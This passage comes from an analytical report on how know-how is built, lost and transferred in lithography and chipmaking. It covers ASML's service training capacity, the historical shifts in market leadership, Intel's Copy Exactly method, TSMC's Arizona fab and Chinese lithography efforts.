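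More routine documents give a better idea of what the manual leaves to experience. The associate engineer's daily checks include listening for odd noises and looking for vibration, which requires knowing how a machine normally sounds and behaves. Applied Materials' *客戶技術支援工程師的一天* ("A day in the life of a customer engineer") follows an engineer whose customer reports a fault in one chamber of a tool. Checklists and a procedure manual cover the work, including how to make the tool safe. The engineer questions the customer, collects data with a diagnostic tool and, "after analysis", decides that the power supply needs replacing, but the account does not explain how the engineer ruled out other causes. Much of that reasoning may be relational knowledge, which the engineer could explain to anyone who asked.

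### How fast a service workforce can grow

ASML's *Customer support* puts its support workforce at around 10,000 people. That includes applications specialists, who help customers get better results from the machines, so the number of service engineers is lower. When ASML announced a net cut of about 1,700 jobs in early 2026, it said customer support would keep expanding, according to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026).

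Suppose ASML wanted to train another 10,000. It planned for Tainan to train 360 engineers a year, and it expects Phoenix to train 2,000 a year eventually. With those two centres alone, the job would take:

10,000 ÷ (360 + 2,000) ≈ 4.2 years

At the 1,000 or so a year that Phoenix was first designed for, it would take more than seven years. Some people will also leave. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives an attrition rate of 4.1% for the whole company in 2025. If support staff leave at that rate, about 410 will go in the first year and more in later years as the workforce grows, so doubling it would take a little under six years.

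These estimates could be too high or too low. Both centres also train customers' engineers, and Phoenix runs further courses for existing staff, so new recruits will not fill every place. But ASML has nine training centres, so its total capacity is larger than that of these two.

The calculation also leaves out the months that a recruit spends learning from experienced colleagues in a fab. A simple formula can include them:

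N₁ = N₀ + min(C, mN₀/τ) − aN₀

N₀ is the number of experienced engineers now, and N₁ the number a year later. C is the number of people the centres can train in a year, m the number of trainees per experienced engineer at a time, τ the years each trainee needs supervision, and a the share of engineers who leave each year. The "min" means that the smaller of the two limits, classroom places or supervision, determines how many people qualify.

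ASML's advertisements confirm that experienced engineers coach new ones but do not give a ratio. If there is one trainee for every five experienced engineers (m = 0.2) and supervision lasts a year, 10,000 experienced engineers can supervise 2,000 trainees in the first year, fewer than the 2,360 that the two centres could take. By the third year there are enough supervisors, and the centres' capacity becomes the limit. Doubling still takes just under six years.

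But ASML can build more centres. If classroom places were unlimited, the workforce would grow each year by m/τ − a. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| One trainee per five engineers, one year of supervision, 4.1% attrition | 15.9% | 4.7 |
| Nobody leaves | 20.0% | 3.8 |
| Supervision lasts 18 months | 9.2% | 7.8 |
| Supervision lasts six months | 35.9% | 2.3 |
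| One trainee per ten engineers | 5.9% | 12.1 |

Supervision matters most, since halving the time it takes saves more than two years, while ending attrition altogether saves less than one. Letting each engineer supervise twice as many trainees saves just as much as halving the time, so AI advice to novices could help by shortening supervision or by letting engineers supervise more trainees. It would help little as long as classroom places were the limit. The formula slightly underestimates the time needed when training is long, because it ignores the wait before the first trainees qualify.

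The 15.9% in the first row is ambitious but not absurd, since ASML's whole workforce grew roughly 11% a year between August 2020 and November 2025, from about 25,800 to about 44,000. The formula also assumes that ASML can find recruits. In IO+'s *‘Technology defines the future, but talent makes it possible’* (2026), ASML's head of human resources, Cristina Monteiro, puts Europe's shortage of qualified semiconductor staff at more than 100,000. She was asking schools and companies to train more people, so she had reason to stress the shortage, but one close to that size would slow hiring however many supervisors ASML had.

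A newcomer that started with only 100 experienced engineers and grew at the same rate would need about 31 years to reach 10,000. But it would need far fewer than 10,000 engineers to look after its first machines, and it could grow faster by hiring experienced people from elsewhere or giving each expert more trainees.

### Safety rules, access and waiting

There is good evidence that these times reflect safety rules, access and scheduling as much as the difficulty of the work. Associates in Tainan must follow a two-person rule and lock off the power before certain jobs, however quickly they learn. New recruits in the United States must be eligible for access to export-controlled technology before they start, and they must learn each customer's site rules. Before Phoenix opened, they also had to travel to Asia or Europe for courses.

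Trainees also spend time waiting for a chance to practise. A fab that loses thousands of dollars for every minute its EUV machine is down will not stop it to train someone. An engineer looking after one machine would see a quarterly maintenance job only four times a year, and might never see a rare fault. Someone with unlimited access to a spare machine could presumably learn the same tasks sooner. Clayton Patch, ASML's head of customer support in the United States, told Reuters that former military staff who have worked on fighter jets are often ideal recruits, which suggests that some of the skill carries over from other complex machines.

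Safety rules and access explain less of the time it takes to reach the higher grades. Engineers who apply for technical support jobs may already have their clearances and know the site, yet ASML still prefers two or three years' experience. They may have spent some of that time waiting for unusual faults to occur, but they also had to learn to tell those faults apart. ASML has not published a breakdown of the time.

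An AI system that could read fault records from every machine would not have to wait for a rare fault to occur at one fab. But a technician acting on its advice would still have to lock off the power and get the customer's permission to stop the machine.

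## How lithography makers lost their lead and their accumulated skill

The lead in lithography machines has passed from one company to another at least five times since 1965. The companies that fell behind had experienced engineers, and most invested heavily in the next type of machine. Some of their know-how went out of date when the machines changed, and some probably faded as the companies built fewer machines. But money, customers and government policy also contributed to these declines, so the role of lost know-how is easy to overstate.

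### From Perkin-Elmer to Nikon

The first lithography machines, called aligners, printed by casting a mask's shadow onto a wafer. A contact aligner pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask and contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner held the mask slightly above the wafer, which protected both but blurred the pattern. In the early 1970s Perkin-Elmer, an American instrument maker, introduced an aligner that used mirrors to project the mask's image onto the wafer. *Perkin Elmer*, a page on the Chip History website, says that only 10 or 20% of chipmakers' chips had been working, and that the new machine reputedly raised this to around 70%. By the mid-1970s, Perkin-Elmer sold more chipmaking equipment than any other company.

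Another American company, GCA, then took the lead with the stepper, which projects a reduced image onto one small area of the wafer, moves the wafer and repeats. Chuma and Aoshima (2003), in *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*, put GCA's share of the world stepper market at about 90% around 1980. Nikon introduced its first stepper in 1980, which came out of a research programme partly funded by the Japanese government. Nikon overtook GCA in Japan in 1983 and led the world market by 1990. Canon passed GCA too, and until about 1995 the two Japanese companies together held 70 to 75% of the market.

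For *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Henderson and Clark collected sales figures for each type of lithography machine up to 1986. In every case the leader in one type did badly in the next.

| Type of machine | Leading seller's share | Share of the leader in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, under 1% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
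| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The last row is the least certain, because second-generation steppers had not been on sale for long.

### Rivals' machines dismissed as copies

Henderson and Clark explain the pattern by distinguishing component knowledge, which is about how each part works, from architectural knowledge, which is about how the parts affect one another. An architectural innovation changes how the parts affect one another but keeps the basic idea behind each part. Once an industry has settled on a design, its engineers stop discussing the architecture. Their knowledge of it remains in their habits: whom they talk to, which information they ignore and what they try first when something goes wrong.

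These habits can work without anyone understanding them. One carmaker's usual design methods had worked well with ordinary steel, "although no one knew quite why". When it used them to design a bonnet in a new, lighter steel, the bonnet vibrated with the engine. Collins found similar ignorance at the laboratory that had thought its transformer's inductance was insignificant.

The most detailed case is Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half of the market for contact aligners in 1973. That year it became the first company to offer a contact aligner that could also work in proximity mode. Both kinds of aligner have a mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer. In a contact aligner, the gap matters only while the operator lines the two up, because pressing them together makes them parallel for the exposure. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask parallel to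 the wafer, at exactly the right height, during the exposure. Its performance depends as much on its connections to the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper used a slightly modified version of its old mechanism in the new machine.

When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper's engineers blamed distortions from wafer processing, which had caused most of the trouble with contact aligners. Canon then brought out its own proximity aligner. A team at Kasper examined it and called it "merely a copy" of a Kasper machine. The team had judged it by the standards they used for contact aligners, so they overlooked the redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper's sales fell steadily, and the company left the industry in 1981. If its engineers had recorded "processing error" as the cause of each complaint, an AI system trained on those records would probably have made the same diagnosis.

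GCA's engineers also called Nikon's stepper a copy at first, and they may have had some reason to. *FAB / VOL. II*, an online history with no named author, says Nikon bought a GCA stepper and took it apart in Tokyo. But Nikon had since changed how the optics fitted into the rest of the machine, and GCA's engineers had great difficulty working out why it performed better. GCA had organised them by component, so few were responsible for how the components interacted. Perkin-Elmer's engineers made a similar mistake about steppers in general. They correctly forecast how each part would improve, but did not see that better lenses and resists together would give the stepper a decisive advantage.

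Henderson and Clark interviewed more than a hundred people, gathered data on every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986, and sent their draft histories to participants for correction. But they conducted the interviews in 1987 and 1988, when everyone knew which machines had succeeded, and people explaining a failure in hindsight can easily attribute it to a blind spot. We also don't know how often a company correctly dismissed a rival's machine as a copy. Henderson and Clark acknowledge other causes too. Kasper struggled to build an accurate automatic alignment system and to run a large factory, and it changed its top managers several times.

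Their account also concerns know-how that these companies had kept. Kasper's engineers still knew how to build a contact aligner, but customers increasingly wanted something else.

### How ASML overtook Nikon and Canon

ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between Philips, the Dutch electronics company, and ASM International. In 1990 it had less than 10% of the market. Chuma and Aoshima give the shares for the years in which it caught up:

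| Period | Nikon | Canon | ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 45% | 29% | 14% |
| 1998 | 44% | 23% | 23% |
| 2000 | 36% | 21% | 30% |
| First half of 2002 | 31% | 20% | 45% |

Part of the last increase came from ASML's 2001 purchase of a competitor, Silicon Valley Group (SVG), which had bought Perkin-Elmer's lithography business in 1990. Adding SVG's sales to ASML's would have raised ASML's share for 2000 from 30% to 37%.

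A popular explanation for the rest is that ASML built its machines from modules bought from specialists, while Nikon and Canon made nearly everything themselves. The Economist (2009) quotes an interviewee, Maris, who says that this let ASML innovate faster. Chuma and Aoshima, who interviewed staff at all three companies, disagree. ASML's engineers had to tune each machine after assembling the modules, because small differences in wiring and piping could affect its accuracy. This tuning took far longer than assembly. ASML needed four to ten days for assembly, another 20 to 30 for adjustment, and 20 to 30 more for reassembly and adjustment at the customer's fab. Nikon was somewhat slower, needing six to ten days, 40 to 60 and 30 to 50 for the same stages.

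Outside suppliers had not always been an advantage either. GCA and Hitachi also bought their lenses from Zeiss, at a time when Nikon and Canon were making better ones themselves. *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry* (Chuma, 2005) lists buying from Zeiss as one reason both companies left the market.

Chuma proposes that modules also helped ASML through what he calls "interim modularity". Even a rough division into modules makes a machine easier for outsiders to understand while it is still in development. Engineers at a supplier, a university or a chipmaker can see which part of a problem is theirs and discuss it with the others. IMEC, a Belgian research institute where ASML installed many of its early machines, was a good place for these discussions. In a 1999 project, staff from five resist makers and five chipmakers worked there with an ASML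 machine. ASML learned how its machine behaved with other companies' materials and processes, which it could not have done alone.

Nikon and Canon exchanged information with individual customers but had nothing like IMEC. Their Japanese customers were also secretive. A Canon executive told Chuma and Aoshima that, until a few years earlier, lithography makers had known "almost nothing" about what happened inside a chipmaker's clean room. According to Maris, the Japanese toolmakers were secretive too. He says that when a machine broke down at Samsung, 20 Japanese engineers would put a tent over it so that nobody could watch the repair, whereas ASML showed customers the problem and how it would fix it. Much of this knowledge was what Collins calls relational, and ASML's way of working gave people more chances to share it.

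The evidence for interim modularity is indirect. Chuma counted papers at the industry's main conference and found that ASML, Philips and Zeiss increasingly wrote theirs with outsiders from the mid-1990s, while most of Nikon's and Canon's had no outside co-authors. But chipmakers may prefer to work with the company whose machines they already plan to buy, in which case the joint papers were partly a result of ASML's success.

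### What happened to the in-house craft

Nikon and Canon had craft skills that ASML lacked, but these became less valuable during the 1990s. Industry experts told Chuma and Aoshima that the two companies made better projection lenses until the middle of the decade. Then lens makers began using a new type of interferometer, which measures the errors in a light wave after it has passed through a lens. Engineers at all three groups could then use a mathematical method to trace each error to its cause and correct the lens systematically, and the difference in quality virtually disappeared. Casting the machine's metal body also depended on a moulder's skill until better furnace control made it easier.

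Other skills lost their value because the machine changed. A chief engineer at Canon who worked on the stages said that about 90% of the know-how for solving problems came from rules of thumb that engineers had found in measurements, and only 10% from theory. If a new model resembled the old one, engineers could gradually explain some of these rules and use them in the design. But in the late 1990s the industry moved from steppers to scanners, which move the mask and wafer together during exposure, and most of the rules for steppers stopped applying.

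This should have hurt ASML too, since its engineers also had to learn how scanners behaved. But they had less invested in the old way of working, and Zeiss, Philips and the companies at IMEC could help them with the new one.

### Customers, money and government policy

Nikon's decline might also have had little to do with know-how. Its main customers were Japanese chipmakers, which had more than 90% of the market for one important type of memory chip in the 1980s. When they lost ground to foreign competitors in the 1990s, Nikon would have sold fewer machines even if its engineers had done everything right.

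Chuma tested this explanation with market shares from 1986 to 2003. He converted each company's share s to ln(s/(1 − s)), a standard way to model a quantity that must stay between 0 and 100%. He related the result to world chip sales two years earlier, Japan's share of those sales, and whether DUV machines had begun to outsell older types, which happened in 1998. Nikon lost share when Japanese chipmakers did, but it also lost share in the DUV period after allowing for the other two factors. The estimated effect, −0.36, would have reduced a 45% market share to about 36%. ASML's share rose in the same period, and Canon's showed no clear change.

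So weak demand in Japan was probably only part of the explanation. But Chuma had just 18 years of data, and the DUV variable could reflect anything else that changed around 1998, so it cannot show that ASML's engineers knew more than Nikon's. In 2004, ASML and Zeiss agreed to pay Nikon about $147 million in licence fees to settle a patent dispute, so some of what Nikon knew was evidently still valuable.

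Money mattered more at GCA. Its machines had a reputation for poor reliability. *FAB / VOL. II* says that customers' Nikon steppers ran about ten times as long between failures, although it is a weak source for such a large difference. Around 1990, Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers with government funding, helped GCA develop much better steppers. But chipmakers had already set up their factories around Nikon's and Canon's machines, so few bought the new steppers. GCA's engineers had recovered much of their technical ability by the time its owner, General Signal, closed the company in May 1993.

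ASML could easily have gone the same way. According to *The Fab visualizations*, from the same online history, ASML's supervisory board considered closing the company more than once. Henk Bodt, a Philips board member, secured 30 million guilders, which paid for the engineering of the PAS 5500, the modular machine that ASML introduced in 1991. Had Philips refused, ASML might have failed for lack of money, and people might now attribute that failure to something its engineers didn't understand.

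Perkin-Elmer's case is different again, because much of its know-how survived after the company gave up its lead and then its business. SVG continued to develop machines that combined scanning with stepping, which became the industry's standard approach. After 2001 the former Perkin-Elmer operation in Connecticut became part of ASML. Many of the people and methods remained through these changes.

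### Immersion and EUV

In 2004 ASML, Nikon and Canon were still competing closely. The next change was immersion, which puts water under the lens so that a machine can print finer lines with the same light. ASML had early immersion machines with customers by 2004, and Nikon followed with production machines about two years later. Canon worked on immersion too but never became a significant supplier of immersion machines. Chipmakers that had developed their processes on ASML's machines had good reason to buy more of them. It also helped that ASML's machines had two wafer stages and could measure one wafer while exposing another.

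Nikon and Canon both built experimental EUV machines in the 2000s, but neither turned one into a product, partly for reasons unrelated to their engineers' skill. In the late 1990s the United States government let ASML into the EUV programme at its national laboratories but was reluctant to admit Japanese companies. The cost of development was another obstacle. Without an EUV product, Nikon and Canon never had the years of running machines in customers' fabs that taught ASML and Cymer so much.

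As of 2026, Nikon still sells immersion machines. Canon sells machines for less demanding layers and a nanoimprint tool, which stamps the pattern into the resist instead of printing it with light. Both companies' older machines are still useful enough that Chinese engineers have sought second-hand parts taken from them. Both companies still know how to make lithography machines, but they never acquired a large part of the know-how that EUV requires, and acquiring it now would be very hard.

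### How skill fades when production stops

Companies can also lose know-how that they once had. Economists call this organisational forgetting, and usually model it by treating experience as a stock that wears away:

Eₜ₊₁ = δEₜ + qₜ

Eₜ is the stock of experience in month t, measured in units built, and qₜ is the number built that month. The retention rate, δ, is the share of the old stock that survives until the next month. If δ is 1, the company forgets nothing and the stock is simply everything it has ever built. A second equation connects experience to the labour that each unit takes:

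labour per unit = A × E⁻ᵇ

A is the labour needed when the stock is one unit, and b measures how quickly the company learns.

The best-known estimate of how fast a manufacturer loses experience comes from aircraft. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) studied the labour that Lockheed needed to build each L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner. Lockheed built about 250 of them, and its output fell sharply in the mid-1970s before partly recovering. If workers had forgotten nothing, each aircraft should have taken less labour than the last, but labour per aircraft rose after output fell. Benkard estimated that about 4% of the stock of experience disappeared each month. At that rate, 61% is left after a year and 38% after two.

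The effect on labour depends on b. On a traditional learning curve for aircraft, each doubling of experience cuts the labour per unit by 20%, which makes b about 0.32. With that value and Benkard's rate of forgetting, a factory that stopped for a year would need about 17% more labour for its next unit. After two years it would need 37% more, which is still far less than a factory that had never built one would need.

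A company can also lose experience without stopping production, if its output falls. When a company builds q units every month and retains a fraction δ of its experience from one month to the next, its stock of experience levels off at q/(1 − δ), or 25 months' output when δ is 0.96. A company that built three times as many machines as its rival would eventually have three times the experience and need about 30% less labour for each machine. A company that loses customers for any reason, such as a slump in Japan, may therefore become less efficient and then lose more customers.

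Nobody appears to have published an equivalent estimate for a toolmaker, and Lockheed's figure may not apply to one. That figure describes repeated assembly work, and part of the loss presumably came from workers who were laid off or moved to unfamiliar jobs. A lithography maker keeps its drawings, software and test records when production falls, and its field service engineers continue to repair machines it no longer builds. But it builds fewer units of each model than most aircraft makers, so a few departures could take away a larger share of what its staff know. ASML, Nikon and Canon could estimate their own rates of forgetting if they have kept monthly records of output and assembly hours.

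## What moves and what stays behind when a technology is transferred

A company that lacks know-how can try to get it from someone who has it, through documents, machines, experienced staff, the original suppliers or some mixture of these. American laboratories, Soviet bloc industries and the chipmakers Intel and TSMC have all taken part in such transfers. Some recipients matched the original from the first wafer, while ASML needed most of two decades to turn a laboratory prototype into a machine for mass production.

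### The American EUV prototype of 2001

In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed EUV LLC to pay three US national laboratories to develop EUV lithography. Semiconductor Digest put the budget at $250 million over three years. Gwyn and Wurm's *EUV LLC* (2008) says that the programme's aims included passing the technology to industry, and that it later grew from three years to six.

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation*, Sandia designed and assembled the prototype, called the Engineering Test Stand, while Lawrence Livermore coated and tested masks and mirrors and Lawrence Berkeley measured how the optics performed in EUV light. When the partners completed the prototype in April 2001, programme manager Chuck Gwyn said that "we have proven that EUV lithography works", according to Sandia's *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-making Machine*. The next step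 was to hand the technology to lithography companies.

Machine Design's *Lithography's latest leap* put commercial production at least four years away. ASML hoped to deliver its first machines to Intel in 2005, according to Hetzner (2021) in *‘Gone too far’*, but the technology became commercial only around the start of 2019, about 18 years after the Machine Design forecast.

Most of the delay probably came from unsolved engineering problems. The laboratories couldn't hand over a light source for mass production because they didn't have one. *EUV lithography passes first test* (June 2002) reported the first printing on the test stand with a high-power source, which used a 500-watt laser. The lasers in ASML's later 250-watt sources were of a different type and delivered 43 times as much power. Nobody could have taught ASML and Cymer how to reach 250 watts in customers' fabs, because nobody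 had done it. It took them about seven years, which alone accounts for half of the 14-year overrun.

The US government had been reluctant to let Japanese companies into the programme, but Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, still made progress. This also suggests that the laboratories' unwritten knowledge of light sources was not decisive.

Contamination is a less clear case. Lennie Klebanoff, who led Sandia's work on it, told Sandia Lab News that the control EUV required was "frightening", because the mirrors could have no more than several atomic layers of dirt on them. ASML could use what his team learned, but tin and stannane caused new problems once far stronger sources had run for weeks. Some expertise also stayed with the laboratories, or grew there afterwards. I-Connect007's *Extreme EUV for Chip Manufacturing* describes a later agreement in which ASML worked with Livermore's supercomputing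 staff, with help from Berkeley specialists in modelling laser plasmas.

The time ASML needed to reproduce the laboratories' results would be a direct measure of the missing know-how, but neither ASML nor the laboratories seem to have published that figure.

### Soviet and East German copying

The Soviet Union got far more hardware than ASML did. According to a CIA report, in the late 1970s alone Moscow acquired thousands of pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The main Soviet chip centre, Zelenograd, started "literally from scratch" with Western technology. East Germany relied heavily on the Stasi, its Ministry of State Security. The CIA's *Science and Technology in the German Democratic Republic* rated the Stasi the most successful service in Eastern Europe at acquiring technology illegally.

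Chipmaking machines built in the Soviet bloc often worked badly. The CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974) describes a factory that stopped using East German diffusion furnaces because they performed so poorly. These furnaces drive impurities into silicon to control how it conducts electricity. The CIA had also heard that East German mask aligners were a main cause of low yield (the share of chips that work). Hungarian engineers built three or four machines for testing chips, but none operated successfully. East Germany was trying to buy many of the machines it claimed to make. Poland bought a complete production line from France, and the CIA expected Poland to soon have the most modern chip industry in Eastern Europe.

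Even with Western machines, the Soviets took years to copy Western technology. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) estimates that Soviet engineers needed at least three years to adapt an American chip and reach pilot production. It also cites an estimate that Soviet factories would have produced more than ten times as much in the same floor space with American processes and equipment. The Soviets also took longer to copy IBM's System/360 computers than IBM had taken to develop them.

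The same analysts found many causes for all this besides missing tacit knowledge. Materials and parts usually arrived in poor condition and often late. Before 1980 the Soviet Union bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon abroad, and when Western governments restricted the sales, it continued to get silicon through intermediaries. Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting monthly quotas, so they avoided changes that might interrupt production. Manufacturers took no responsibility for how a product performed after it left the factory. A Soviet toolmaker therefore had little equivalent of the field service engineers who bring customers' problems back to ASML.

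East Germany's one-megabit memory chip helps separate the role of skill from that of supply. The country's leaders approved the project in February 1986. Carl Zeiss Jena and another state company, Elektromat Dresden, developed much of the equipment themselves, including electron-beam writers, coating machines and ion-beam etchers, according to Jungle World. Their engineers had working samples by September 1988 and began a pilot series in 1989, so they evidently knew enough to make the chip. But DDR Museum's *GDR 1 megabit memory chip* says each one would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart, which Toshiba had already mass-produced for two years.

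East German spies had also obtained chip and microprocessor designs from Toshiba. *Out of Sight*, a study of the spy Gerhardt Ronneberger, concludes that such successes did nothing to narrow the gap with the West. In 1985 Ronneberger was negotiating to buy 50,000 simpler memory chips from South Korea for about half what they cost to make in East Germany. The sellers agreed to print an East German manufacturer's name on them.

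American intelligence estimated that the West's lead over the Soviet Union in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s, largely because of the equipment the Soviets had acquired. The US government had reason to stress how much the equipment had helped, because it wanted tighter export controls. But a gain of that size would be hard to explain if machines were useless without the people who had built them.

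### Intel's Copy Exactly

Intel had trouble moving technology even between its own factories. It developed each new manufacturing process at one site and then transferred it to others, where yields predictably fell before they recovered. Intel (1998) called this dip the "Intel U", after its shape on a chart. The receiving engineers usually used the transfer to install newer machines, change suppliers or adjust recipes. In one generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and the factory needed about a year to match the original's yield.

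Under Copy Exactly, engineers reproduce everything that might affect the process, unless an exact copy is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. They compare the new factory with the original at four levels, and move on only when the results at one level match statistically:

1. the inputs to each machine, such as gas flows, temperatures, pressures and electrical power;
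2. the result of each process step, such as the thickness of a film;
3. test structures that combine several steps;
4. the finished chips.

If a result doesn't match, the engineers look for the difference that caused it. They must not compensate by changing another setting, because that could affect something they aren't measuring. They record every known difference in the equipment, with its possible risks and a plan to correct it. Later improvements go into all the factories at about the same time.

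Under these rules, Intel would not let an engineer switch to a different pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line, even if the pressure stayed the same, because two pumps that behave alike in ideal conditions might behave differently as they age or when the pressure changes suddenly. The rules can look absurd, but the length of an electrode's cooling hose had once had a catastrophic effect on a process, and few people would have thought to specify that length.

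Copying also makes faults easier to trace. Testing every combination of n differences between two factories takes 2ⁿ experiments, which is four for two differences but 1,024 for ten. In one transfer, a subtle fault weakened the chips' metal lines. The engineers had so few differences to check that they narrowed the cause to two possibilities and, within a week, traced the fault to a mistyped value in a recipe.

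With Copy Exactly, two new factories matched the original's yield, and by the late 1990s Intel said that new factories routinely did so from their first wafers. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, blamed "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output in an earlier generation. Both accounts come from Intel, which also gave its factories joint management teams during the same period, so copying may not be the only reason for the results. Intel's engineers were not keen on the idea at first. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a transcript of a talk at Stanford, an Intel executive recalls that the 21 people at the meeting where he proposed it wanted a vote, and that he agreed but claimed 22 votes for himself, enough to outvote them all.

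Toolmakers normally improve their machines all the time, but under this method an improvement must work on Intel's development line before it can reach the other factories. A copied machine must match the original down to the diameter of its pipes, the revision of its circuit boards and the version of its software. WikiChip describes a procedure for parts suppliers in which Intel approves the first example of a part, locks the specification and audits it every year. So a toolmaker has to know exactly what it built last time, including details that its own drawings may not specify.

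Copy Exactly transfers knowledge that nobody has recognised. Engineers can copy a hose without knowing that its length matters, although the length would be easy to write down if they knew. The laser builders Collins studied did something similar when they copied the position of a capacitor from a laboratory whose laser worked. Copy Exactly also includes skill. Intel reproduced its training methods, and Meyer, a critic of the approach, quotes a plant manager who said that it covered "what the human being does and how they interact with the machine".

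The method has two limits that matter for an AI system. It requires a working original to copy, so it doesn't help engineers develop a new process. It also makes factories identical, so their data is poor for learning which details matter. If every factory uses a hose of the same length, telemetry can't show what happens when the length changes. Somebody would have to vary the length deliberately, which the rules discourage.

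### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple, Nvidia and others, began building its first advanced American fab in 2021. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, postponed the planned start of production from late 2024 to 2025 and said there weren't enough skilled workers, Fortune (2023) reported. AnandTech's *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* specifies that he meant people with the expertise to install equipment in a chip factory. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help and to train local workers. Quartz, citing Nikkei Asia, put their number at more than 500.

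A lack of skill was only one cause of the delay. According to Construction Dive, labour shortages, COVID-19 and licensing problems had already delayed the project by three to six months. A TSMC spokesperson quoted in EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient* said a fab of this size normally takes two and a half to three years to build. Liu called the original schedule aggressive. TSMC also wanted to bring in its own staff, which gave it a reason to stress the shortage of Americans who could do the work.

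In the end the fab began mass production in the fourth quarter of 2024, as TSMC had originally planned, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). TSMC told a Taiwanese official that it hadn't expected the trial run to go so smoothly. In July 2026 TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that the fab's yield was no worse than at its flagship fab in Taiwan, according to Mail.ru's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*, which cites Reuters. He gave no figure, and nobody outside TSMC appears to have checked the claim.

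TSMC has cut the time it takes to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which credits experience with local suppliers, regulations and project management. Little of that experience concerns how to run the machines. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment will start to arrive at the second Arizona fab in the fourth quarter of 2026. TSMC still introduces each new process in Taiwan before transferring it, so Arizona's engineers have a working version to consult.

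### Why some transfers worked

The times below measure different achievements, so only the two Intel rows are directly comparable.

| Transfer | What the receiver had | What it lacked | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratories to ASML | Prototype, publications, continuing support | A production light source, which nobody had | About 18 years to commercial use |
| American chips copied in the USSR | Designs to copy, Western machines | Reliable supplies, the original makers' help | At least 3 years to pilot production |
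| East German megabit chip | Some Western designs, home-built machines | Reliable supplies, low-cost production | Under 3 years to working samples |
| Intel before Copy Exactly | The original process and its engineers' help | An exact match with the original | About 1 year to equal yield |
| Intel with Copy Exactly | The same process, machines, suppliers and training | Very little | Equal yield from the first wafers |
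| TSMC in Arizona | A working process, hundreds of experienced staff | Enough local installers | 3 to 4 years from the start of construction to mass production |

In every quick transfer, the process already worked somewhere, and the receiver could keep consulting the people who ran it and buy from the same suppliers. But Intel and TSMC were transferring technology between their own plants, so the sender wanted the receiver to succeed and paid for whatever was missing. The Soviet Union lacked suppliers, good management and the original makers' help, so it is impossible to tell how much the makers' help alone would have mattered. Chinese companies now trying to copy lithography machines also lack several of these things.

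The comparison between Intel's earlier and later transfers is the most informative, because the company and many of its people stayed the same. Intel improved its transfers mainly by stopping engineers from making changes, which required a working original more than exceptional skill at the receiving site.

Explanations based on tacit knowledge also have a selection problem. People look for what was missing when a transfer fails, and unwritten know-how is always a candidate because nobody can list it. Few people ask whether a successful transfer needed any. If Arizona's yields had disappointed, Liu's remark about skilled workers would probably have become a standard example of know-how that can't be transferred.

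A fairer test would have engineers predict, before a transfer, which missing knowledge will cause trouble, and then compare their predictions with the faults that appear. Intel's records of equipment differences could have supported part of this test, because engineers noted the risks in advance. Counting how many later faults came from a listed difference, and how many from something nobody had noticed, would show how much of the relevant knowledge Intel's engineers could already state.

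## Chinese attempts to reproduce lithography machines

Chinese companies and state institutes are trying to build lithography machines without ASML's help. Export controls stop them from buying EUV machines and some of the newer immersion DUV ones, so they rely on their own research, second-hand parts and people who used to work for ASML. By late 2026 they had a laboratory machine that made EUV light, and a few immersion machines were reaching chipmakers for testing or were about to. Most public information about these projects comes from unnamed sources or the companies' own announcements.

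### SMEE's late immersion machine

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) started in 2002. Its SSA600 machines can print chips of the 90-nanometre generation, a label that no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. Its next model, the SSA/800-10W, uses immersion lithography and is supposed to reach the 28-nanometre generation, which TSMC has produced since 2011. Tech Wire Asia's *China is anticipating its first 28nm lithography machine* reports that SMEE expected in 2020 to deliver the first one by the end of 2021, and gives a new date of the end of 2023. The United States did not put SMEE on its export blacklist until December 2022, so the listing cannot explain the first delay.

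In December 2023, Zhangjiang Group, a state-backed company that controls one of SMEE's largest shareholders, announced the machine on WeChat. Its shares rose by 8%, and it then deleted every mention of the machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company claims chipmaking tool breakthrough*. Hutcheson suggests in *The Chip Insider®* that censors may have acted because of the claim that the machine could print 28-nanometre chips. The company might instead have deleted the mentions because the machine wasn't ready, and outsiders cannot tell which happened.

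News about immersion machines then stopped mentioning SMEE. In September 2025, *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, had begun trials of an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China had "created a buzz" with a DUV machine a few years earlier, but that he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

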